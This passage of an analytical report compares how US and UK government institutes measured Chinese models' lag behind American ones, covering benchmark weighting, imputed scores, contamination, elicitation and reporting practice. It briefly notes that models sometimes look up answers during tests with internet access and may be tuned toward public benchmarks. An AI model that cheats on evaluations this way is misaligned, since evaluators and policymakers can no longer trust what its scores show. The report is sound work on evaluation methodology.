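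These figures are only illustrative. They rest on the assumptions that one benchmark represents the whole evaluation, that all its tasks are equally hard, and that American progress is steady, but the American lead grew unevenly. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025, the rise to Opus 4.6's 999 in February 2026 averaged only 33 points a month. At that rate, the two flaws would equal 1.1 and 3.9 months of American progress.

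Pooling many benchmarks dilutes a flaw in any one of them. CAISI gives equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. With a one-parameter model, two models that took the same tasks get the same ability if they have the same weighted share of successes, no matter which tasks they solved. A weighted average of the published scores should therefore come close to the full calculation:

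| Benchmark | Weight | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro minus GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | −14 | −39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | −17 | −33 |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | −16 | −34 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | −5 | −7 |
| FrontierScience | 10% | +2 | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | −1 | −6 |
| Three mathematics tests | 20% | +3 | −2 |
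| Weighted average | 100% | −7.7 | −20.0 |

A deficit of 7.7 percentage points in the average corresponds to 199 points on CAISI's scale, and a deficit of 20.0 corresponds to 460. Each percentage point corresponds to about 23 to 26 points on the scale, or a little over 0.4 months.

A flaw that reduced V4 Pro's score by 5 percentage points on PortBench alone would lower its average by half a point and add about 0.2 months to its lag. The same drop on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has twice the weight, would add about 0.4 months. But a flaw that reduced its score by 5 points on every benchmark, such as a faulty copy of the model, would lower its average by the full 5 points and add about 2 months, if it did not affect the American models.

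Those 2 months are much longer than the 0.6 months in the first example because real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 88% of the easy half of a test and 12% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. To raise that average to 55%, it needs about 82 more points of ability, not 35, because a small improvement changes few results on tasks that are very easy or very hard for it.

An error of this size could affect policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. If the lead were really 6 months instead of 8, democracies would have a quarter less room to slow down.

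### Imputed scores and wide intervals

V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an imputed score. CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking puzzles and used item response theory (IRT) to predict the results on the rest. Suppose a model attempts 60 equally hard tasks out of 100 and solves 30. The other 40 tasks are 400 points harder, so the model's odds of solving each one are one tenth as high. Its predicted success rate on them is 9%, which adds 3.6 tasks and brings the imputed score to about 34%. Applying the 50% success rate to all 100 tasks would have greatly overstated the score.

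The predicted results add no information about the model, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the tasks the model attempted. CAISI reports a standard error of 2.9 points for GLM-5.2's score on the same puzzles, but for V4 Pro it publishes neither a standard error nor the number of puzzles attempted. The puzzles are the only hacking test listed for V4 Pro, so they carry a fifth of the weight. If V4 Pro's true score on them were 42%, its lag would be about 0.8 months shorter.

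Kimi K3 had the opposite problem, with complete results on too few tasks. UK AISI and CAISI estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, and reported a wider interval than for other models. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much wider. If a model solves 32% of $n$ equally hard pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of its ability is

$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n \times 0.32 \times 0.68}},$$

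which is 58 points for 41 tasks. The 95% interval is then about ±114 points, four times as wide as V4 Pro's. The real interval will differ, because ExploitBench gives partial credit.

Even a wide interval does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but scored 5 points higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a lead that could be due to chance. If CAISI had used only ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 would have looked much weaker than Mythos Preview.

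A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends a broader family of statistical models, which can also break down the variation in results by source. A reader could then see how much an estimate depends on the choice of tasks.

### Which side does each limit disadvantage?

The limits in the earlier sections do not all favour the same country. In this table, "measured" means that somebody has published a number for the effect, and "argued" means that there is only a reason to expect it:

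| Limit or choice | Side it tends to disadvantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American models tested with filters off | Chinese, if readers take the result as a comparison of products on sale | Argued |
| Trained refusals left on | American on hacking, if those models refuse more | Measured for GLM-5.2 on ten tasks, absent for American models |
| Chinese models tested without their developers' help | Chinese | Argued |
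| Z.ai's mathematics prompt used for GLM-5.2 | American | Measured for GLM-5.2, absent for American models |
| Little time with a new model | Chinese, since the American comparison models are usually more familiar | Argued |
| One simple agent for every model | Unclear, perhaps Chinese | One measured hint, from SWE-Bench Verified |
| Tight token budgets | American, if the leading models gain more from extra tokens | Measured among American models, absent for Chinese ones |
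| Equal token budgets despite unequal prices | Chinese, if the question is what a fixed sum can buy | Prices measured, effect on scores absent |
| Tester's own copy, with fewer bits per parameter | Chinese | Measured as small on older models, absent for long agent tasks |
| Public tasks in training data | American, if Chinese developers filter their data less | Difference between public and private tests measured, cause argued |
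| Outdated American comparison models | American | Argued, with one case in CAISI's Kimi K2 Thinking report |
| Unannounced changes to hosted models | Either | Changes measured, effect on government scores absent |

Several of these effects work in opposite directions within the same evaluation. In the GLM-5.2 tests, switching off the filters helped the American models, and the apparent lack of discussions with Z.ai may have hurt GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's mathematics prompt helped GLM-5.2.

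Adding up the rows would not show the direction of the overall bias, because most have no number. Some could amount to a tenth of a month and others to two months. The prompt and the filters also affect different domains, so their effects would only partly cancel out.

### What DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scores higher on 13 and V4 Pro on 8, usually by less than 5 percentage points. CAISI reads these results as putting V4 Pro only about two months behind.

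But DeepSeek made a more modest claim in the text, putting V4 Pro's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. It also wrote that the model approached Opus 4.5, then about five months old, on its internal agent tests. The two organisations' estimates are therefore 2 to 5 months apart. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sides with CAISI. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, he cites DeepSeek's concession to argue that V4 cannot compete with the leading American models.

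The strongest signed criticism of CAISI's figure appears in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of Brand and Lambert's newsletter on open models (2026). Florian Brand, who wrote most of the critique, argues that three benchmarks account for the large difference in scores: CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has an imputed score; PortBench, which is private to CAISI; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. He also argues that CAISI's simple agent software fails to bring out what the models can do.

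Brand is right about the three benchmarks. In the weighted average, they account for 17.8 of the 20.0 points by which V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5, and for its entire deficit against Opus 4.6. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 score about the same, much as they do in DeepSeek's report.

His doubts about the individual scores explain less. If CAISI dropped hacking and weighted the other four domains equally, V4 Pro would still trail GPT-5.5 by about 15 points. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is also unlikely to matter much, because CAISI used the same method for every model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each scored about 6 points lower in CAISI's tests than on the official leaderboard, so the method may have lowered V4 Pro's score by a similar amount.

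### Did the choice of benchmarks decide the result?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side tested. DeepSeek's comparison with American models doesn't include hacking benchmarks or ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro did badly on both in CAISI's tests. It does include tests of factual recall in English and Chinese, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 8 to 12 points. Only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified appear in both comparisons.

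CAISI says it committed to its suite beforehand, which rules out choosing benchmarks because V4 Pro failed them. The suite still isn't neutral, because someone had to decide that hacking should count for a fifth of the total. That choice is reasonable for an institute concerned with national security, but a company that wants help with mathematics would learn more from the three mathematics tests, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

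CAISI's chart of the dispute is less balanced than its headline estimate of 8 months. One half of the chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, and the other half shows only the benchmarks in CAISI's suite where V4 Pro lags. The 8-month estimate uses the whole suite, including the tests where V4 Pro did well.

### Did V4 Pro see the public tasks in training?

Contamination would also make a developer's results look better than those from a government's private tests. The broadest evidence comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which measured how many months open models took to match closed models' scores on each benchmark. The gap was about 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones. These results fit both DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's surprisingly well.

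The researchers suspect that open-model developers filter benchmark tasks out of their training data less thoroughly, or tune their models towards the tests. But they also name causes that would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the tasks away from the developers, and some hosts serve faulty copies. During ARC-AGI-2 tests, American companies' own servers have received the hidden tasks, while Chinese developers' servers mostly have not, so any leak would help the American models.

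CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, which avoids the problem of outside hosts but not the problem of leaked ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Contamination cannot explain V4 Pro's largest deficit, on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI describes that benchmark as public, and any training on its puzzles should have raised V4 Pro's score.

The contrast between V4 Pro's results on the two software tests is also weaker than it looks. When the scores are converted to odds and put on CAISI's scale, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 50 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 110 on the private PortBench. That 60-point difference is about one standard error, if CAISI measured Opus 4.6 about as precisely as it later measured Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 shows no contrast on this scale, since it trailed Opus 4.8 by about 135 points on both tests.

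Some of the better evidence that public benchmarks overstate V4 Pro's abilities comes from DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results on 30 private programming tasks taken from the work of the company's engineers. V4 Pro solved 67% of them, against 70% for Opus 4.5 without extended thinking and 73% with it. V4 Pro therefore did about as well as an American model roughly five months older, on tasks that probably suited DeepSeek's own model. But with only 30 tasks, a difference of 3 percentage points is a single task. UK AISI also found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks.

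### Did CAISI get less out of V4 Pro?

SWE-Bench Verified helps to separate elicitation from contamination, because DeepSeek and CAISI both reported scores on it:

| Model | DeepSeek's report | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |

V4 Pro scored 7 points lower in CAISI's tests. The different prompts, agent software and budgets are a more likely cause than contamination, because the tasks come from the same benchmark. These differences seem to have lowered V4 Pro's score by about 5 points more than Opus 4.6's. Some of this may be chance, since CAISI's standard error for V4 Pro on this benchmark was 2.8 points.

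Brand and Lambert would expect such a loss, because developers train their models to work in programs such as Claude Code, which have more features than CAISI's agent. They want testers to use the software and prompts that work best with each model. They argue that simple set-ups mislead, and cite Bun, a large program that developers have moved from one programming language to another. The move took a million lines of changes, and some benchmarks suggest that models can't do such work. The example is weak evidence against PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. It also doesn't show whether better software would help V4 Pro more than its American rivals.

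CAISI can answer doubts about its set-up by pointing to its check on GPQA-Diamond and to its use of the same budget and agent software for each model. Neither explains the result on SWE-Bench Verified, because GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve an agent and the same set-up may not get the best performance from every model.

Still, the effect of elicitation would have to be large to close the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. CAISI's three agent benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, together have 40% of the weight in its average. If CAISI's set-up lowered V4 Pro's score on each of them by 5 points more than it lowered the American models' scores, V4 Pro's average would be 2 points too low and its lag about 0.8 months too long. For V4 Pro to be level with Opus 4.6, the extra loss would have to be about 19 points on each benchmark. Nobody has published a measurement of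 a loss close to that size for V4 Pro.

The choice of benchmarks therefore explains most of the dispute, and a weaker set-up for V4 Pro may explain up to about a month. Contamination probably contributes, but its effect is the least certain of the three. Outsiders could settle some of this by running V4 Pro on the public benchmarks with better agent software. They could not check PortBench or the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the same way, and those two account for half of V4 Pro's deficit against GPT-5.5.

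### Is CAISI biased?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". There are grounds for suspicion. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

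A motive doesn't show that CAISI's numbers are wrong, however, and CAISI has published results that don't suit that message. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, writes that various evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. The dispute is about how large the lag is and whether it is growing.

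### Disagreements that are not testing errors

Two flawless evaluations could still find different lags, because a model can be two months behind in mathematics and ten months behind in hacking. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single "distance" hides which abilities the models have. He also disagrees about the overall size of the gap with Brand, who thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones in real use.

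Kimi K3's hacking scores were much weaker than its general ones, which may reflect uneven ability. The Decoder suggests this could be a result of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. An American official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training data would contain little hacking. The accusation is unproven, but if it is correct, better elicitation would recover little, because Kimi K3 never learned the skill.

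Evaluations also differ on whether the American lead is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, while The Decoder points out that it has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's general index, on which the gap has been roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1. These indexes combine different benchmarks, so the gap can widen on one and hold steady on another without either being faulty.

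Changing the benchmarks in an index can also change the gap between models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. The firm had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one that tracks made-up answers, so part of the gap comes from the new benchmarks. The article also describes real causes that could widen the gap, such as tighter control of rented chips and better defences against distillation.

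The word "behind" can also mean two things. CAISI's 8 months is how long ago American models were as good as V4 Pro is now. A policymaker may instead want to know how long Chinese developers will need to match GPT-5.5. If Chinese models' scores rise by 40 points a month, closing the 460-point gap would take 11.5 months, but at 80 points a month it would take less than 6.

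## Do different governments' tests of the same model agree?

CAISI and UK AISI have both published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used different tasks, budgets and copies of the models, so each institute's results are a check on the other's. Their results agree closely on GLM-5.2's skill at short hacking tasks, and most of the apparent disagreements come from testing different things.

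### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested twice

| | CAISI, V4 Pro | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Five fields, including cyber | General capability, cyber, agent security, safeguards | Cyber only |
| Hacking tasks | 285 puzzles, some results imputed | The same puzzles and 41 browser vulnerabilities | 70 short tasks, and simulated networks such as "The Last Ones" |
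| Budget | 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle | The same, and 300 messages per vulnerability | 2.5 million tokens per short attempt, 100 million per network run |
| Host | CAISI's cloud servers | CAISI's cloud servers, at FP8 | Unnamed, but not the developers |
| Elicitation | Developer's recommended settings, standard agent | Developer's recommended settings, standard agent | No specific tuning |
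| Lag | About 8 months overall | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | GLM-5.2: 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on networks. V4 Pro: 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on "The Last Ones" |

Both institutes found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although they list no hacking task in common and CAISI probably allowed far more tokens per task. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result depended heavily on the token budget or on a fault in one institute's copy of GLM-5.2.

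They could still both have placed GLM-5.2 too low, because neither reports tuning its prompts or tools to suit the model on hacking tasks.

The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is also only approximate. On CAISI's puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, but it shows that two models can be rated "similar" with scores 7 percentage points apart.

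The 4-month and 7-month lags for GLM-5.2 both come from UK AISI's results, so differences between the institutes can't explain the gap. Task length is a more likely cause. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no simulated network test, so nobody knows whether CAISI would also have found a longer lag on one.

The obvious explanation for the difference between the 8-month and 5-month estimates for V4 Pro is that they cover different subjects, since hacking makes up only a fifth of CAISI's overall estimate. On hacking alone, both institutes put V4 Pro below Opus 4.6. UK AISI found it level with Opus 4.5, which CAISI did not include in its published comparison. If Opus 4.5 would solve about 32% of CAISI's puzzles, as V4 Pro did, their results agree. If it would solve 43%, the budgets, the copies or CAISI's imputed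 score might explain the difference.

### Has the gap narrowed?

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It made the earlier measurements internally and has published only the range, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks and set-up were the same.

The new range also leaves out V4 Pro's weakest result. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the best closed models on cyber, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than 7 months. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is better for short tasks, where the two recent lags are 4 and 5 months.

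CAISI's finding that the overall gap is widening could still be right, because Chinese developers may be catching up in hacking while falling further behind in other fields. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 3 to 7 months is close to UK AISI's range, but it covers general ability, so it is not a second measurement of the lag in hacking.

### What the joint exercises tested

Several institutes could run the same test on the same model to find out how much a score depends on the tester. The closest published attempts come from three joint exercises by the network now called NAAIMES. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role and found no exercise later than July 2025.

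| Exercise | Who led it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore | A pilot |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Safety in ten languages, and cyber |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | Agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and cyber |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the leaders of the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers that exercise's multilingual part, which tested languages including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu and involved every member of the network except the United States. The United States did not take part in the third exercise either.

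In these exercises, the institutes mostly did not repeat one another's tests. In the multilingual part of the second exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform, while other institutes helped with the languages and the analysis. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, though the records don't show whether the two countries chose this role. A report published under nine institutes' names may therefore contain results that only one of them produced.

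*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language and ran each task once. The paper identifies the models only by letter. Model A, a large closed-weight model, behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, in 23%.

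People at the institutes and two other language models graded the answers. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Both models were usually more lenient than the people, but stricter in Mandarin. Two governments using different graders could therefore publish different scores for identical answers.

### What happened when institutes changed the settings

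In the cyber part of the third exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They used CAISI's version of Cybench, and UK AISI proposed shared code to connect the models to its Inspect software.

The institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens, a temperature of 0.7, and access to a command line and Python. They then changed one setting at a time:

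| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no gain for Model E on Cybench, although 81% of its failures there had hit the lower limit |
| Two prompts asking for more reasoning | Intercode scores 1 to 6 points lower, but no significant effect overall |
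| No command-line tool, or no Python tool | No significant effect overall, because the models found workarounds |

The temperature result shows how two careful testers could disagree about Model E but agree about Model F. Seah and colleagues suggest that other sampling settings caused the difference between the models. Model F's settings already ruled out the least likely tokens, so raising the temperature did less damage.

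Working around missing tools took many more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A tester with a tight token budget might have concluded that the missing tool mattered much more.

Faults in the test environment were another source of error. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed every attempt. An automated scan found internet problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks.

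An institute that allowed internet access might therefore have reported much higher Intercode scores, though some of the increase could have come from cheating. NAAIMES advises testers to switch off internet access for tasks that don't need it, because models sometimes look up the answers.

The exercise doesn't show how much scores differ when institutes use the same settings. Seah and colleagues' main statistical analysis has terms for the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. To estimate the difference between institutes, each one would have to run the full baseline separately and publish its own score.

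The token result is also out of date for leading models. Models E and F gained little beyond 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found newer closed models still improving on hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens.

### When both governments are right

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, test the same closed model. Northland has an agreement with the developer and tests the model with its filters off, so the model scores 60%. Southland has an ordinary customer account, and the filters lower the score to 40%. Both also download and test the same open-weight model, which scores 45% in both tests.

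Northland announces that the open model is 15 points behind, while Southland announces that it is 5 points ahead. Both are right, because Northland compared what the models can do and Southland compared what people can get from them.

The estimated lag would differ too. If an unfiltered closed model from eight months earlier also scored 45%, Northland would put the open model eight months behind, but Southland would find no lag. Southland's estimates would also change whenever the developer tightened its filters, even if the models stayed the same.

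Testing only open-weight models would remove this problem, but a government still needs computers to run them. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Such an institute would probably have to rent a hosted copy, which may perform differently from the one CAISI runs on its own servers.

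Even testers who use an ordinary account can depend on the developer's goodwill. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark designed by an African research community. The Uhura team tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues recommend that every institute in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

### What testers should report

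Readers can sort out these disagreements only if testers publish their settings. CAISI released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. In February the network published a list of areas of agreement. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says it reflects many of CAISI's own efforts.

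UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends that testers state their purpose in advance and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. It also recommends that they describe the elicitation for each test separately, check their results for faults and include estimates of uncertainty.

In its more specific guide of July 2026, the network (NAAIMES) asks testers to record the model's version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs it. Testers should also state whether safeguards were on and why, report the reasoning effort alongside the results, run each task several times, and keep full logs and the exact version of the test code. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting results at matched token budgets.

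The guide leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents, which is a large gap for governments that test models' hacking abilities. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The members also haven't settled how much testers should disclose, what they should prioritize when money is short, or how flexible a standard report form should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). It makes exceptions for dangerous material, working jailbreaks and test questions that could leak into training data. None of these exceptions would normally stop a tester from publishing the host, number format or token budget.

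The Canadian institute also wants almost every result to have a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

### Two CAISI reports, item by item

CAISI's short December 2025 note on Kimi K2 Thinking and its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 show how much reporting can vary within one institute. The note came out before all of this guidance, and the assessment is dated the same month as the network's guide, so comparing them shows how much readers can learn from each, not whether CAISI broke a rule.

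| Item | Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Not stated | Stated: downloaded weights, and cloud services for American models |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Partly: filters off for three American models in capability tests, unclear for older ones |
| Version | Partly: names and one release date | Partly: names and one release date, no snapshots of hosted models |
| Number format | Not stated | Stated: FP8 |
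| Host | Not stated | Stated: CAISI's own cloud servers, with the types of chip |
| Prompt | Not stated | Partly: mathematics prompt in full, system prompt only as "developer-recommended" |
| Agent scaffold | Refers to an earlier report | Partly: Inspect's ReAct agent, no version number |
| Token or message budget | Refers to an earlier report | Stated for all four agent benchmarks |
| Repeats | Refers to an earlier report | Not stated for capability tests |

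CAISI refers readers of the Kimi note to its September 2025 report on DeepSeek for its methods. That report can cover general methods, such as the agent software. But Moonshot didn't release Kimi K2 Thinking until November, so the report can't include the host, number format or settings that CAISI used for it.

The note also gives no margins of error, which makes some results hard to interpret. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models, but the model scored 40% on Cybench, against 49.5% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If each model tried each of Cybench's 40 tasks once, each score would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference would be more convincing if CAISI ran each task many times.

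The GLM-5.2 report does give standard errors, so readers can partly work out the missing number of repeats. Rearranging the usual formula for the standard error $s$ of a score $p$ gives the number of independent answers behind the score:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}.$$

Applied to scores in the CAISI report, this gives:

| Model and benchmark | Score and standard error | Estimated answers | Questions in the benchmark |
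|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 197 | 198 |
| GLM-5.2, SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 215 | 58 |
| Mythos Preview, SMT 2025 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 39 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 465 | 489 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 248 | 489 |

These estimates suggest that GLM-5.2 took GPQA-Diamond once and the SMT mathematics test about four times, and that CAISI tested V4 Pro on only about half of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks. For the other four models in the report, the same calculation gives between 465 and 500 answers, close to the full 489. Rounding makes the estimates approximate, and they would be wrong if CAISI calculated its errors differently.

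This matters for the dispute over V4 Pro, which scored 7 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's. If the tasks CAISI used were harder than the rest, part of that difference would come from the choice of tasks rather than from weak elicitation.

CAISI could have prevented this uncertainty by adding a column to its results for the number of tasks and runs behind each score. Its whole description of the GLM-5.2 set-up takes little more than a page, so the same details would fit even in a short note like the one on Kimi K2 Thinking.
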